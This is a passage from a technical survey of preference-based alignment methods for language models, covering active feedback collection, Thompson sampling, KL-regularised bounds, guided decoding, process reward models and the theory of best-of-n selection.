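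The same approach works when annotators rank several responses. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, also leads to a good pessimistic policy, but fitting the whole ranking at once uses a large log more efficiently.

The weak point is the assumption that rewards are linear. For nonlinear rewards, the paper's error bound contains a term that does not shrink as the log grows, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a better bound exists. Developers usually also train the layers beneath the final one, which changes the features, so the theorem does not apply directly to their reward models. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to implement their algorithm directly with a neural network. They see their analysis as justifying simpler forms of caution, such as penalising distance from the original language model during training.

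### Asking people to compare two responses

A fixed log may lack the comparison that would correct an error, but a system that collects feedback can obtain it. The contextual dueling bandit is the standard model of this process. In each round, a prompt arrives, the system chooses two responses, and a person says which is better, so the system observes a preference but never a numerical reward.

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) defines the regret of a round as the reward of the best response minus the average reward of the two shown. In the earlier example with responses A to D, the best is C, with a true reward of 0.8. Showing B and D, whose true rewards are 0.5 and 0.4, gives a regret of 0.35. Showing C and D gives a regret of 0.2. Showing C twice gives zero regret, but the system learns nothing from the comparison.

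How much this regret matters depends on who sees the responses. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between feedback from users and from paid annotators. Users need good responses in every round, so the total regret matters. Annotators can safely compare bad responses, so the aim is to reach a good final policy with as few comparisons as possible.

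### Active preference optimisation

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, address the case of paid annotators. Their method assumes a linear reward and a fixed set of prompts and responses. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate θ from the comparisons collected so far.
2. For each prompt, find the pair of responses whose difference in reward is most uncertain.
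3. Choose the prompt whose pair has the greatest uncertainty.
4. Ask an annotator to compare that pair, and add the answer to the data.

The uncertainty in step 2 has the same form as the pessimistic rule's penalty, but it is applied to the difference z between two responses. This method seeks out responses with little evidence, which the pessimistic rule avoids. After T comparisons, it averages the T estimates of θ and returns the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. This final rule is greedy, but by then the method has collected evidence in every relevant direction, so a high estimate is less likely to depend on one lucky win.

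Das and colleagues measure regret by the gap on the worst prompt. Their bound, without logarithmic factors or the dependence on the size of θ, is

d × √(κ / T)

Halving the regret therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The constant κ is the largest possible value of 1/(P × (1 − P)), where P is the probability that one response beats another. It is 4 if all pairs are evenly matched and about 150 if rewards can differ by up to 5.

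The paper also proves that choosing prompts at random can fail. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts with two responses each. All but one of the prompts provide information about the same feature, and the remaining prompt also depends on a second feature. With 100 comparisons on random prompts, there is at least a 98% chance that the system never samples the unusual prompt and learns weights that select the worse response to it. The regret is then 9.2 on that prompt, but less than 0.001 on average across all prompts. The result therefore matters much more when a rare failure would be serious than when the goal is average quality.

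The full algorithm refits the model and checks every pair after each comparison. With 10,000 prompts and 16 responses to each, it checks 1.2 million pairs per round. The practical version collects comparisons in batches, uses a simpler uncertainty matrix, and can compute all the feature differences in advance.

In one experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. A reward model trained on 5% of the data, chosen by this active method, predicted preferences more accurately than one trained on 40% chosen at random. Das and colleagues then trained the language model against each reward model. In about 60% of comparisons, the active method with 10% of the data produced a better response than the random method with 40%.

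A dialogue experiment with Gemma 2B gave a similar win rate. More than half of its training pairs were deliberately chosen to be close calls, which favors careful selection of questions, and another reward model judged the results instead of people. Both experiments used the learned reward to train a language model, so they support the method of collecting comparisons more directly than they support greedy selection at inference time.

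*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists later work that adapts D-optimal design to preference collection. D-optimal design is a classical statistical method that chooses observations to minimize the volume of the confidence region.

### Thompson sampling

Asking about the most uncertain pair can mean showing users two poor responses. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores while also favouring good responses. The system keeps a posterior distribution, which gives each possible θ a probability based on the evidence so far. It draws one θ from this distribution and acts as if that θ were correct. When evidence is scarce, the draws vary widely and the system tries different responses. As evidence accumulates, the draws become similar and the system settles on responses that are probably good.

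For dueling bandits, Li and colleagues draw two values of θ independently. For each draw, they select the response with the highest reward under those weights. The user compares the two responses, and the stated preference is used to update the posterior distributions. The responses shown to users are the output, so there is no separate final policy.

The worst-case regret of ordinary Thompson sampling is higher than it needs to be in standard linear bandits. "Feel-Good" Thompson sampling corrects this by making the posterior more optimistic. In the dueling version, the probability of each θ is proportional to

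prior(θ) × exp(−η × L(θ) + μ × G(θ))

L(θ) is the total Bradley–Terry loss on past comparisons. G(θ) is the sum, over past rounds, of the reward gap there would have been between the best available response and the opposing response if θ were correct. G(θ) favours weights under which a much better response was available, which encourages the system to look for it. Subtracting the opposing response's reward is new in this version and makes G(θ) depend only on differences in reward, as the comparisons do.

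With suitable settings, total regret over T rounds is at most about d × √T, where d is the number of features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. But the upper bound is weak for language models. With 4,000 features, the bound on average regret per round falls below 1 only after about 16 million rounds, even without the constants.

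Drawing from the posterior also takes substantial computation. Li and colleagues use Langevin sampling, which makes repeated gradient steps on all past comparisons and adds random noise to each. The algorithm also needs the best response under each drawn θ, which is easy to find in a short list of candidates but impossible to find exactly among all possible texts.

The experiments used artificial data with 32 options, 5 to 15 features and 2,500 rounds, and none involved a language model. The method had much lower regret than existing algorithms based on upper confidence bounds. It also performed well without the optimistic term, which suggests that the term matters more for the proof than for performance in these tests.

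### Thompson sampling with a language model

Liu and colleagues apply the idea to text. Their algorithm draws a reward function from the posterior and chooses the best response under it. The choice of the opposing response depends on who will make the comparison:

- With users, the algorithm draws further reward functions until one of them favours a different response. Both responses are then plausible candidates for the best.
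- With annotators, it chooses the response for which the result of the comparison is most uncertain, measured by the variance of the predicted preference.

Neither step can be done exactly. The practical method, SEA, replaces the posterior with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, and picks one at random instead of drawing from the posterior. Instead of searching over all texts, it draws M samples from the current language model and takes the one that the chosen network scores highest. The first response is therefore selected by best-of-M sampling with a randomly chosen reward model.

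Each answer updates both the ensemble and the language model. SEA also trains the language model on comparisons judged by the ensemble, which require no human effort. It normally returns a single response from the trained language model, but it can also use the ensemble for best-of-n sampling. SEA must generate M candidates per prompt, update several reward networks and continually retrain the language model. Liu and colleagues support the method with experiments instead of a regret bound.

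The experiments tested SEA on the Reddit summarisation task with Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, mostly using the annotator version. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many comparisons as ordinary online training to reach the same win rates. The user version gave the best responses during learning. The annotator version produced a better final policy than choosing the pair with the greatest uncertainty, the principle behind active preference optimisation. Exploration therefore seems to work better when it considers quality as well as uncertainty, even if nobody will use the responses generated during learning.

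With a fixed language model, training the reward ensemble improved best-of-n only at first, because the language model limited the quality of the candidates. The version that also trained the language model continued to improve.

A reward model supplied the preferences in most of these tests, and it always gave the same answer to the same question. The results were noisier when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The savings could be smaller with real users, who disagree and change their minds.

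### What a KL penalty changes

The methods above aim for the highest reward. Language model developers often subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model, and maximise

average true reward − (1/η) × KL divergence from the reference model

The best policy is then the KL-optimal policy from earlier sections, with the true reward r in place of the score and η in place of β. A larger η means a weaker penalty.

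The KL penalty makes small errors in the reward estimate much less harmful. Under a greedy rule, an error of 0.1 in each of two estimates can reverse their order and reduce the reward by up to 0.2. Under the KL objective, a small error changes the probabilities only slightly, and near the optimum a slight change has little effect on the objective. The loss is about η/2 times the variance of the error. When η is 2, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 cause a loss of about 0.01, and errors a tenth as large cause a hundredth of that loss. Since estimation errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√T, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

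Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, turn this into a bound on the amount of feedback. Ignoring logarithmic factors, coming within ε of the best policy takes a number of observations proportional to

max(η² × D², η/ε)

where D measures how well the reference model's responses cover the possible errors in the reward. Earlier analyses required a number proportional to 1/ε². With ε at 0.01, 1/ε is 100 and 1/ε² is 10,000. Coverage affects only the first term, so it stops mattering once ε is small enough. The algorithm collects its data in two stages and does not need to seek out uncertain responses.

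A matching lower bound shows that when η is larger than 1/ε, the required number is again proportional to 1/ε². A system that selects very strongly for high scores therefore loses most of the benefit.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, remove the coverage condition. Their optimistic algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses it has little evidence about. Total regret grows with log T instead of √T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, although η and the complexity of the reward model multiply the logarithm. The theorem assumes that the system observes a noisy numerical reward, such as whether an answer is correct. They state that known techniques extend the result to comparisons.

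These bounds measure regret against the best policy under the KL objective, which is an easier target than the best response. If the reference model gives A, B, C and D equal probability, the KL-optimal policy with η = 3 has an average true reward of 0.62. A system that matches this policy has no regret by this measure, but its average true reward is 0.18 lower than that of a system that always returns C.

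### The planning oracle

Both KL analyses separate learning the reward from acting on it. They assume a planning oracle, a procedure that takes any reward function and produces the policy proportional to p(y | x) × exp(η × r(x, y)).

Rejection sampling is a natural substitute for the oracle because it can sample exactly from this policy without changing the language model's weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the system accepts each response with probability exp(η × (r(x, y) − 1)). Zhao and colleagues also mention Gibbs sampling and repeated training on preferences.

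The counts in the theorems include feedback from people but not these draws, whose number can grow exponentially with η. A system that stops after a fixed number of draws, or uses soft best-of-n instead, only approximates the policy in the proof.

Both papers also assume realisability, which means that the true reward is one of the functions the reward model could represent. More feedback can then identify it. Realisability fails if people's preferences are circular or if the reward model cannot express a distinction that people care about, and more comparisons will not remove the resulting error. Neither paper tests this assumption on real reward models.

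### Learning to select without a given reward model

Hanneke and colleagues study selection and learning together, without assuming a linear reward or an existing reward model. In their setting, every response is either good or bad, and the reference model gives a good response to each prompt with probability at least γ. The training data contains m prompts, each with k labelled responses. For a new prompt, the system gets k unlabelled responses and must return a good one.

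Selection is learnable if and only if the set of candidate reward functions has finite alignment dimension. This dimension is defined using pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair belong to the same prompt. Given d pairs, there are 2^d ways to choose a winner in each. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which some set of d pairs has, for every one of these choices, a candidate function that marks all the winners good and all the losers bad. In such a set, past answers may reveal nothing about the next pair.

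Selecting a good response can be much easier than learning the reward. Suppose each prompt has two possible responses. The first is always good, and the second may be good or bad, with no pattern across prompts. No amount of data on other prompts helps predict whether the second response is good, so the reward function is not learnable. But the alignment dimension is zero, and the system succeeds by returning the first response whenever it appears among the samples. A reward model fitted to the data could rate both responses as equally good and then pick the second when it is bad.

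Pessimism can also fail in this setting. In a variant of the example, the two responses swap roles on one unknown prompt. For a new prompt, the data are then consistent with one function under which the first response is bad and another under which the second is bad. A pessimistic rule gives both responses the lowest reward and has no basis for choosing between them. The alignment dimension is only one, so another method can still learn which response to select.

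That method learns to compare pairs and runs a tournament among all k responses. To fail with probability at most ε, it needs about (1/γ) × log(2/ε) responses per prompt and a number of training prompts proportional to

(k² / ε) × (d + log(1/δ))

ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is now the alignment dimension and δ is the chance that training goes wrong. If γ is 0.2 and ε is 0.05, k is 19. With an alignment dimension of 10 and a δ of 0.05, the formula gives about 94,000 training prompts, each with 19 labelled responses. The lower bound in the paper is far smaller, so the true requirement is unknown.

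Hanneke and colleagues also give an example in which selecting with any reward function learned in advance fails if the function only labels responses good or bad. Real reward models give numerical scores, and a suitable numerical score would work in that example. They leave open whether such scores are enough in general. They calculate the alignment dimension only for small constructed examples and report no experiments. They also assume realisability and several labelled responses per prompt, whereas preference data usually has a single comparison between two responses, a case they leave to future work.

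## The case for guiding or training the model instead of selecting

Selection can return only what the reference model generates, so a system may need thousands of samples to find a good response that the model rarely gives. The system also generates n responses to every prompt and discards all but one. Some researchers therefore apply the preference earlier, by steering the text while the language model is generating it, training the model so that one response is enough, or putting better examples in the prompt before sampling.

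### Scoring an unfinished response

Steering requires a score for incomplete text. A value function V provides one by giving the average score that the finished response would get if the reference model wrote the rest.

Suppose responses A and B from the earlier example begin with "Yes", while C and D begin with "No". The value before the first word is 0.525, the average of the four scores. It falls to 0.3 after "Yes" and rises to 0.75 after "No".

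Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use these values to change the probability of each possible next token z:

new probability of z ∝ p(z | x, text so far) × exp(λ × V(x, text so far, z))

With λ at 2, the probability of "No" rises from 50% to 71%. At each token, this rule provably gives the best trade-off between the expected gain in value and the KL divergence from the reference model.

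The result only approximates the KL-optimal policy for whole responses, because V averages the scores, while that policy depends on an average of their exponentials. If one token always leads to a score of 0.6 and another leads equally often to 0.2 or 1.0, both have a value of 0.6, so the token rule treats them alike. The KL-optimal policy with β = 5 would favour the riskier token by a factor of 3.8.

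Computing V exactly would require listing every possible ending, so developers train a network to approximate it. Mudgal and colleagues compare two ways to train it. The older method, FUDGE, samples complete responses from the reference model and trains the network to predict the final score from each partial text. Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average score, so the network learns the value function. Their own method, CD-Q, uses the real score only at the end of a response. Everywhere else, the target is the average of the network's own predictions one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. CD-Q can therefore learn from text that other models wrote, but training requires access to the reference model's probabilities.

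### Choosing one block at a time

The same value function can also select among short continuations:

1. Draw K continuations of M tokens each from the reference model.
2. Keep the one with the highest value and discard the others.
3. Repeat from the end of the kept text until the response is complete.

Choosing among K continuations for each block generates about as much text as best-of-K, but it can change the probability of a response far more. Best-of-6 makes no response more than 6 times as likely as it was under the reference model. With blocks of 32 tokens, a 256-token response involves eight choices among six continuations, so a response can become up to 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, times as likely. Guidance can therefore produce text that the reference model almost never writes, but it can also greatly increase the probability of text that the value function overrates.

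In one experiment, Mudgal and colleagues rewarded only response length, which a program can measure without error. Choosing among 6 blocks at a time produced responses about as long as best-of-50 did, at a similar KL divergence. The results were weaker when the reward came from human preferences. For helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue, changing token probabilities helped little. Choosing blocks helped substantially but had a lower win rate than best-of-K at the same divergence, and it also did worse than best-of-K on Reddit summaries.

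The accuracy of the value functions probably explains much of this. Mudgal and colleagues' value functions identified the preferred of two complete responses 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training scores. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and divergence. Mudgal and colleagues tried blocks of up to 32 tokens, because longer ones would have lost the efficiency advantage over best-of-K.

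### Why reward models misjudge fragments

A simpler approach skips the value function and gives the unfinished text to an ordinary reward model. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the k most likely next tokens, score the text so far with each one added, and choose the token with the highest value of

language model's output for the token + w × reward

With k at 10, a response of 128 tokens requires 1,280 reward model scores, although reusing stored calculations reduces the computation needed for each one. On dialogue prompts, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% compared with always choosing the most likely token, and GPT-4 rated its responses as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. The GPT-4 result is more informative because the same reward model both guided the text and measured the average reward. Raising w increased the reward up to a point, then reduced it.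 Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours short-term reward over the quality of the whole response.

Reward models usually learn from finished responses, so a fragment is unlike their training data. A reward model may give a low score to an answer that opens with a definition, even if the next paragraph would make it excellent. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that for responses longer than 128 tokens, scores for the first third had little correlation with scores for the full response, even when the fragment ended at a natural break.

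TreeBoN scores partial responses using a language model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes on human comparisons without a separate reward model. A token gets a positive reward if DPO made it more probable, and the score of a partial response is a weighted sum of its token rewards. In one illustration, TreeBoN starts with eight openings, drops the weak ones, and samples four continuations of each one it keeps.

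Qiu and colleagues report that TreeBoN, using the same computation as best-of-n, won 65% of comparisons against it on TutorEval, a set of science tutoring questions, and around 60% on several other datasets. With 6.3% of the computation, TreeBoN still won 55% of comparisons. However, it needs a DPO-trained model, so someone must already have done the kind of training that selection avoids.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) proposes guiding the language model only where it is very uncertain about the next token. The method uses the reward model's gradients to nudge the text towards a higher score. The gains were largest where the base model alone failed.

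### Process reward models and search

Mathematical solutions divide into steps, and a process reward model scores each step. It can learn from human labels that mark each step as valid or invalid, or from the share of sampled continuations that reach the correct answer. A model trained the second way is essentially a value function. The two kinds of training signal can disagree, since a solution may contain an error that a later step corrects.

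Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, model such corrections explicitly. For each step, their scorer, RSP, estimates the probability that the step would break valid reasoning and the probability that it would repair invalid reasoning. The probability that the reasoning is valid after the step is then

previous probability × (1 − break) + (1 − previous probability) × repair

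Suppose a solution's score starts at 1 and its first step has a break probability of 0.4, which lowers the score to 0.6. If the next step has a break probability of 0.1 and a repair probability of 0.5, the score rises to 0.74. Because the final score depends on every earlier step, a label on the final answer also trains the scores of intermediate steps.

These scores can rank complete solutions in best-of-n. Zhou and colleagues, for example, rate a solution by its lowest-scoring step when they use an ordinary process reward model. The scores can also guide a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions, samples possible next steps for each, and retains only the highest-scoring results.

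In 2024, Snell, Lee, Xu and Kumar compared guiding a model with beam search to selecting from its complete solutions on the MATH dataset. Beam search did better when the system could generate only a few solutions, but its advantage shrank and often reversed at larger budgets. On easy questions, more search tended to produce solutions that the reward model mistakenly scored highly.

Experiments by Gan and colleagues show how much the outcome depends on the scorer. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, generated solutions to MATH500 problems, and a single sample was correct 65.8% of the time. The beam search evaluated 16 or 48 candidates at each step and kept four partial solutions. The best-of-n column gives average accuracy for n from 8 to 128.

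| Scorer | Training labels | Best-of-n | Beam search, 16 candidates | Beam search, 48 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised PRM | Steps | 76.0% | 62.3% | 61.4% |
| OVM | Final answers | 77.9% | 73.1% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Steps, on a larger scale | 79.9% | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| RSP | Steps and final answers | 78.3% | 76.0% | 79.8% |

The scorer trained only on step labels raised accuracy by ten points in best-of-n, but in beam search it did worse than a single sample. Only RSP made beam search competitive with best-of-n. In a separate test, removing the final-answer labels from RSP's training lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in best-of-n and 12.5 points in beam search. A bad score in best-of-n can cause one wrong choice among finished solutions, but in beam search it can eliminate every promising solution before any reaches an answer.

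### Training one model to imitate best-of-n

Training a model to imitate best-of-n in a single draw is called distillation. Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimise the KL divergence of the trained model from the best-of-n distribution. Since best-of-n multiplies each response's probability by n × u^(n−1), where u is the quantile of its score, the loss for one prompt is

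average of [ log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) ) − (n − 1) × log u ] − log n

where the average is over the trained model's own responses. The first term penalises departures from the reference model, and the second penalises responses with low scores. With n at 16, the second term is 10.4 nats for a median response, 1.6 for one at the 90th percentile and 0.15 for one at the 99th. The loss therefore gives the model a strong reason to avoid mediocre responses and very little reason to distinguish excellent ones. It reaches zero when the model reproduces best-of-n exactly, including its preference for responses that the reward model overrates.

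This loss averages over responses the trained model generates, so it does little to stop the model from dropping some of the good responses that best-of-n would return. BOND adds the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises the model for dropping them.

BoNBoN, the training method that Gui and colleagues propose, uses the highest- and lowest-scoring of n samples. One part of its loss makes the winner more probable. The other looks at how much training has increased the log-probability of the winner relative to the loser, and pulls that gap towards

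(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

This is the average gap under best-of-n, so the developer does not have to tune a target. For n = 8, it is about 18 nats.

Distillation appears to keep much, but not all, of the gain. In Amini and colleagues' experiments on controlled generation and summarisation, best-of-n remained the most effective method. Their distilled model came closest to it, using 1/n of the compute per response, and did better than models trained with standard reinforcement learning. With n = 8, BoNBoN achieved high win rates on dialogue with little change in response length.

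Balashankar and colleagues compared a model trained with u itself as the reward to BOND and BoNBoN. At a given KL divergence, their model had a higher win rate than either on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same on summaries. Theory predicts only a small advantage, because u is the optimal reward for win rate and log u is nearly optimal. Balashankar and colleagues credit the improvement to estimating u explicitly, by ranking each response against 100 samples from the reference model. With that many samples, there is a 95% chance that every estimated quantile is within 0.14 of the true one.

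### Training the model for the selection step

The model that gives the best single response may not be the best source of candidates for best-of-n. If a system returns only the top-scoring of four responses, three poor ones do no harm as long as the fourth is excellent. Balashankar and colleagues' InfAlign framework trains the language model for the inference procedure the system will use. For best-of-n, it measures how often the best of n responses from the trained model beats the best of n from the reference model.

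InfAlign proves that training a model for a given inference-time procedure reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a transformed reward. For best-of-4, the reward e^(10u), where u is a response's percentile on a scale from 0 to 1, performed close to the best transformation found. Under this reward, moving from the 90th percentile to the top is worth almost twice as much as moving from the median to the 90th percentile. Under log u, the reward used in distillation, the move to the top is worth less than a fifth as much as the move from the median to the 90th percentile. The exponential reward therefore encourages the model to take chances that could produce an exceptional response.

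When scores don't tie, the trade-off between this win rate and KL divergence is the same for every language model and reward model. Developers can therefore compare transformations by calculation before training a model. In experiments with PaLM 2, a Google language model, InfAlign improved the best-of-4 win rate over the strongest alternative by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summaries. A larger PaLM 2 model, which agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, judged the responses.

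The same method can protect against attackers who send many versions of a harmful request and keep the worst reply. For this purpose, the reward is −e^(−10u), which puts most of the weight on avoiding very bad responses. The win rate for the worst of several responses improved by up to 5%.

### Better examples in the prompt

Adding examples to the prompt can also change what the language model writes without changing its weights. *Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) retrieves high-reward examples related to the user's request. The reference model rewrites them in the format and style of the task. The system then places them in the prompt, samples n responses and returns the highest-scoring one.

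If the examples raise the probability of a good response from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of getting one falls from about 15,000 to 150. In tests on mathematics and safety prompts, Lei and colleagues found that their method outperformed best-of-n with the same number of samples and needed fewer samples to match its performance.

In a related method, Yu, Di and colleagues (2025, *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*) add only the model's earlier high-reward responses to the context before generating the next one. They prove that ordinary best-of-n, in which a good early sample has no effect on later ones, is suboptimal if the reference model is a mixture of policies.

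Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, offer a possible explanation for why scored examples help. They prove that a language model's attention layers, with particular weights, can combine examples in proportion to their rewards, much as a basic reinforcement learning update does. They do not prove that ordinary training produces those weights. Scored examples also create a new risk. Best-of-n draws its samples independently, but an overrated example in the prompt can push all n responses towards the same flaw.

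### The reply from defenders of selection

Supporters of best-of-n value how little it requires, since it works through a text-only interface and with any reward model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) counts the ability to adapt to changing objectives among the main advantages of inference-time methods. The alternatives give up some of this flexibility:

| Method | Access needed to the language model | What a new reward model requires |
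|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Finished responses | No training |
| Best-of-Better-N | Finished responses | New scores for the examples |
| Block-by-block selection | Continuations of partial text | A new value function |
| ARGS | Token probabilities | No training |
| Distillation and InfAlign | Weights | Retraining the language model |

Guidance is more flexible than the table suggests in one respect. Mudgal and colleagues applied a value function to larger language models without retraining it, and it performed about as well as best-of-K on those models. They also combined value functions for helpfulness and length at inference time, which kept responses from getting longer but made them somewhat less helpful. Training the language model instead would require a new run for each balance between helpfulness and length.

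Defenders of selection can also cite Sriraman and Block's theoretical argument for well-tuned best-of-n, judged by win rate. But that argument covers only algorithms that draw complete responses, so it leaves out methods that can continue a promising fragment or change the prompt.

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) found that two methods in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. The models tested had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The repeated-sampling baseline chose the most common answer and did not use a reward model, so the result is stronger evidence for sampling over revision than for selecting with learned scores.

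Training and selection also work together. Mudgal and colleagues applied block-by-block selection to a DPO-trained model and needed 8 candidates per block to match the results the original model reached with 32. But when they limited both methods to four candidates, block-by-block selection with the DPO-trained model gave about the same results on helpfulness as choosing the best of its four complete responses.

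## Whether success means expected reward or win rate

Much of the dispute over best-of-n comes from researchers defining success differently. Huang and colleagues judge a selection rule by its expected true reward and find best-of-n lacking. Sriraman and Block judge it by win rate and conclude that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to the best possible.

Expected reward and win rate can rank the same policies in opposite orders. Suppose a steady policy always gives responses worth 2, while a risky policy gives a response worth 10 with probability 0.4 and a worthless one otherwise. The risky policy has the higher expected reward, 4 compared with 2, but its response beats the steady policy's only 40% of the time.

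| Policy | Mean reward | Win rate if the baseline is always worth 1 | Win rate if the baseline is always worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Risky | 4 | 40% | 40% |

The steady policy wins every comparison against the weaker baseline, although its mean reward is half that of the risky policy. Against the stronger baseline, the risky policy has the higher win rate. Changing only the baseline can therefore change a ranking by win rate, but not a ranking by mean reward.

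### Counting pairs in the wrong order

Sriraman and Block also reject squared error as the measure of a reward model's accuracy. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, so they never observe the numerical true rewards needed to calculate squared error. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on best-of-n selection. For responses A to D in the earlier example, multiplying all four scores by ten raises the mean squared error from 0.08 to 29.

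Their alternative is pairwise error, which measures how often the scores and the true rewards disagree about which of two responses is better. Let φₛ(y, y′) be 1 if y has the higher score, 0 if y′ does and ½ if they tie, and define φᵣ in the same way for true reward. Then

ε_pw = average of |φₛ(y, y′) − φᵣ(y, y′)| over pairs of independent responses from the reference model

In the example, the reward model wrongly ranks D above B and C. These pairs account for 4 of the 16 equally likely ordered draws, so the pairwise error is 25%.

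A reward model can have a low pairwise error and a high squared error, or the reverse. A model that multiplies every true reward by ten has no pairwise error but a large squared error. When responses are almost equally good, tiny numerical errors can reverse the order of many pairs. In one of Sriraman and Block's constructions, half of the responses are excellent and the rest are nearly identical in quality. The pairwise error is then at least 6.25%, however small the squared error is, because pairwise error gives these trivial reversals the same weight as serious ones.

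An analysis can ignore the scale of the scores and still measure success by expected reward. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) write the expected true reward of best-of-n as a weighted average over score quantiles, which uses the scores only to rank the responses. They also warn that accuracy averaged over all responses can miss errors among the highest-scoring ones. Best-of-64 takes about half of its responses from the top 1% by score. In one of their simulations, the quality of best-of-n fell at large n even though the reward model had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

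### What a limited number of samples can reach

Sriraman and Block measure coverage by the excess over a chosen level M, as described earlier. They call it the E_M divergence:

E_M(q, p) = sum over all y of max(0, q(y | x) − M × p(y | x))

The divergence is the share of the comparison policy's probability that another policy cannot match if it can make each response at most M times as likely as the reference model does. If the comparison policy always gives one response, which the reference model produces with probability 1/50, the divergence is 1 − M/50 for M up to 50. It is 0.8 when M is 10, 0.5 when M is 25, and zero once M reaches 50.

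Block and Yury Polyanskiy had earlier linked this quantity to sampling. An algorithm needs roughly M samples to imitate the comparison policy to within a given error, where M is the value at which E_M falls to that error. Error here means the total amount of misplaced probability. The measure therefore suits problems where the only way to find a good response is to sample it.

### The bound for best-of-n

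Regret is now the win rate of the comparison policy minus that of best-of-n, with the reference model as the baseline for both. Leaving out constant factors, Sriraman and Block prove that it is at most

n × ε_pw × log(1/ε_pw) + E_M(q, p), where M = n / log(1/ε_pw)

As in Huang and colleagues' bound for expected reward, the error term grows with n and the coverage term shrinks.

The proof moves from the comparison policy to best-of-n in three steps:

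1. **Limit the comparison policy.** Replace it with the closest policy that makes no response more than M times as likely as under the reference model. This lowers the win rate by at most E_M. Judging the limited policy by scores instead of true rewards changes its win rate by at most M × ε_pw.
2. **Compare it with best-of-n on the same samples.** Rejection sampling can imitate the limited policy with n draws, at a cost of at most ½ × exp(−n/M). Best-of-n does at least as well by score, since it returns the highest-scoring draw.
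3. **Return to true rewards.** Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so this changes its win rate by at most n × ε_pw.

Adding these terms gives a bound without hidden constants. Suppose the comparison policy always gives a response that the reference model produces once in 50 draws, and the pairwise error is 1 in 10,000. With M at 50, the bound is lowest at about 230 samples, at 3.3 percentage points, and rises to 20.5 points at 2,000 samples.

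Real reward models are much less accurate than this. The one Mudgal and colleagues used identified the preferred response 71% of the time. If its pairwise error were 29%, then with only four samples n × ε_pw would exceed 1, the largest possible regret. Some of the model's apparent errors reflect disagreement among people, so the true error may be lower, but it would have to be far lower for the bound to be useful. The theorem shows how regret can grow with n but does not predict how well best-of-n will work with current reward models.

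### In what sense best-of-n is optimal

For any selection rule, Sriraman and Block prove, there is a case in which its regret is at least a constant times

the minimum over M ≥ 1 of M × ε_pw + E_M(q, p)

The hard case uses a reward model that gives every response the same score. Suppose that responses making up 1% of the reference model's output are right and all others are wrong. The scores do not help a selection rule find the right responses, and for any given rule, the right responses can be chosen so that it returns one of them at most 2% of the time. A comparison policy that is 20 times as likely as the reference model to return a right response does so 20% of the time. The regret is half the difference between the policy's rate and the rule's, or at least 9 percentage points.

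Best-of-n with the right n matches this limit up to logarithmic factors, without the good worst-case coverage that Huang and colleagues require for their stronger guarantee. But the result concerns the worst case, so another rule can still do much better on a particular problem. The right n also depends on the pairwise error and the comparison policy, neither of which a developer usually knows.

A second lower bound concerns the number of samples. Even with a perfect reward model, a rule that returns one of its samples cannot return a good response it never draws. If good responses have probability 1/50, any such rule needs at least 194 samples to reduce its regret to one percentage point.

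### Returning one of the top few responses

Best-of-N can still get worse as N grows, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It draws N responses, ranks them by score, and returns one at random from the top N/M responses, with N/M rounded up. If N is 64 and M is 16, it chooses among the top four. When N is no larger than M, it is the same as best-of-N.

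The rule comes from maximising the average score minus a penalty on the E_M divergence. The solution keeps the top 1/M of responses by score, makes each of them M times as likely, and drops the rest. Apart from ties, the rule depends only on how the scores rank the responses, and it does not need the reference model's probabilities. If the four samples are A, B, C and D and M is 2, the rule returns C or D with equal probability, giving an expected true reward of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for best-of-n.

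The table compares the two rules when one response in 10,000 is worthless but outscores all the others. The win rates are based on the reward model's own scores and calculated with Sriraman and Block's exact formula, 1 − (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)), where k is the number of responses the rule chooses among.

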